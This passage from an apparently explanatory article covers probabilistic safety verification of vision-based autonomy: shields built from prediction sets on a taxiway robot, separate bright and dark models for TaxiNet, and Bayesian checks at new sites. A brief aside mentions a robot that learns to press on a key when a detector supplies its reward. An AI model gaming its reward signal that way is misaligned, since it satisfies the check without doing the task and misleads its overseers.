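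Suppose an aircraft may be at the left edge of the taxiway pointing left, or on the centre line pointing straight. Turning right is the only safe action in the first state and is acceptable in the second, so the shield allows it. If the aircraft could instead be at either edge, pointing outwards, the left edge requires a right turn and the right edge a left turn. No action is safe in both states, so the shield allows none.

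Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that follows a taxiway, using 5,500 images. They built a model from the confusion matrix of the predicted sets and checked it for up to 30 steps. The shield generally reduced the chance of failure compared with one that relied on the network's top prediction. With 95 per cent coverage, the robot was also more likely to finish its run, but with 99 or 99.5 per cent, the sets were larger and the robot got stuck so often that it was less likely to finish.

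Coverage of 95 per cent applies to one image, not a whole run. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 sets leaves out the true state is 79 per cent. At 99.5 per cent coverage, the chance is still 14 per cent. Coverage is also an average over all states, so the sets could be wrong much more often near the edge of the taxiway if few calibration images come from there.

The shield's guarantee is limited even with perfect perception. Scarbro and colleagues prove that the chance of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1, the strictest value they tested, this bound is 96 per cent for 30 steps. Lowering it to 5 per cent would require a λ of about 0.0017, and the shield would then block many more actions.

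### Separate models for light and dark

The original TaxiNet model combined images taken in different light. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones. They therefore built one Markov chain for each condition and calculated the chance of failure over two stretches of 20 steps.

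| First stretch | Second stretch | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| combined data | combined data | 30.7% |

These are worst cases over starting conditions in which the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent probability of being on the line and pointing straight. The combined model in effect picks the lighting at random again at every step, as if it could change between one picture and the next. Its figure of 30.7 per cent is about ten times too high for a bright run and far too low for a dark one.

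The method summarises each stretch of a run once, recording for every starting state the chance of failure and the chance of ending in each other state. It can then join the summaries in any order without analysing the whole run again. In a test with a simulated racing car, where the stretches were parts of the track, the car failed in up to 34 per cent of runs with four left turns but at most 7 per cent of runs with four right turns, so an engineer would know to work on the left turns.

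If nobody knows the order of conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a limit ε on the chance of failure that holds from one stretch to the next. They take every starting distribution from which the next stretch fails with probability at most ε, whatever the light, and check that the surviving runs end in a distribution with the same property. If so, the chance of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For any mixture of bright and dark they found ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84 per cent for five stretches. For bright light alone ε can be 0.01, and the bound is 4.9 per cent.

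They warn that their models are too coarse for the exact probabilities to be reliable, but they expect the comparisons to be useful. The method also needs an expert to list the conditions and collect data for each. It doesn't test whether the light at a particular airport matches either dataset, and it gives no figure for a wet taxiway without photographs of one.

### Checking the model at a new site

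*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, August 2025) adds a test of whether an interval model still fits at a new site. An engineer collects labelled data there and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that the site's error rates lie within the model's intervals.

Suppose the model allows a miss rate between 0.05 and 0.15, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the test. If the detector misses 10 of 100 obstacles at the new site, the probability that the true miss rate lies in that interval is about 90 per cent. If it misses 20, the probability is about 7 per cent, and the engineer should not rely on the old calculation.

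The result gives a confidence level and a minimum success rate, such as "with 90 per cent confidence, the system succeeds at least 70 per cent of the time". Wider intervals increase the confidence that the new site fits the model, but they also allow worse error rates, which lowers the minimum success rate.

The test gives a separate confidence for each state of the system. The cautious choice is to use the lowest, but a state with little data can make that value very low even when nothing has changed. Peper and colleagues therefore use the median in their experiments, so up to half the states can have a lower confidence than the reported one, possibly including the states next to the lava.

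In a simulated task of reaching a waypoint, the model's predicted chance of success was between 58 and 100 per cent. Four datasets from the original environment had confidences between 65 and 78 per cent. Ten datasets with a large added bias in the position estimates all had a confidence of zero, and their success rates were between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent. The test therefore separated the two groups, but Peper and colleagues left out smaller biases because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects subtle changes.

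### When the policy changes

Retraining the policy can make the error rates out of date even if the site and the detector stay the same. A confusion matrix remains valid if the error rates depend only on the true situation that each row represents. This condition roughly held in the braking study. The calibration data came from a car driving at a constant speed and the test runs from a faster car that braked, yet the calculated ranges still contained the observed safety rate. Distance probably accounted for most of the variation in detection.

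The detector for Guan and colleagues' cube-placing arm accepted a larger share of hovers after the arm's policy was trained. A confusion matrix with a single row for "still holding the cube", estimated from the untrained policy, would therefore have the wrong error rate for the trained one, and more data from the untrained policy would only narrow the interval around the old rate. Separate rows for hovers above and below the tray's rim would have helped, but someone would have had to know that the rim mattered.

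The difference may be larger when the detector also supplies the reward, as with the robot that learns to press on the key.

Scarbro and colleagues collected their calibration images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, but a shield changes the robot's behaviour, and a shielded robot visits some states more often than others. They therefore do not claim that each action the shield allows is safe with the chosen probability. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalculating the sets and repeating the process, but leave this for future work.

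Measuring an error rate of 10 per cent to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 labelled images of one true situation. The taxiing model has 15 combinations of position and heading, so measuring a complete new matrix after each retraining would take about 13,000 images.
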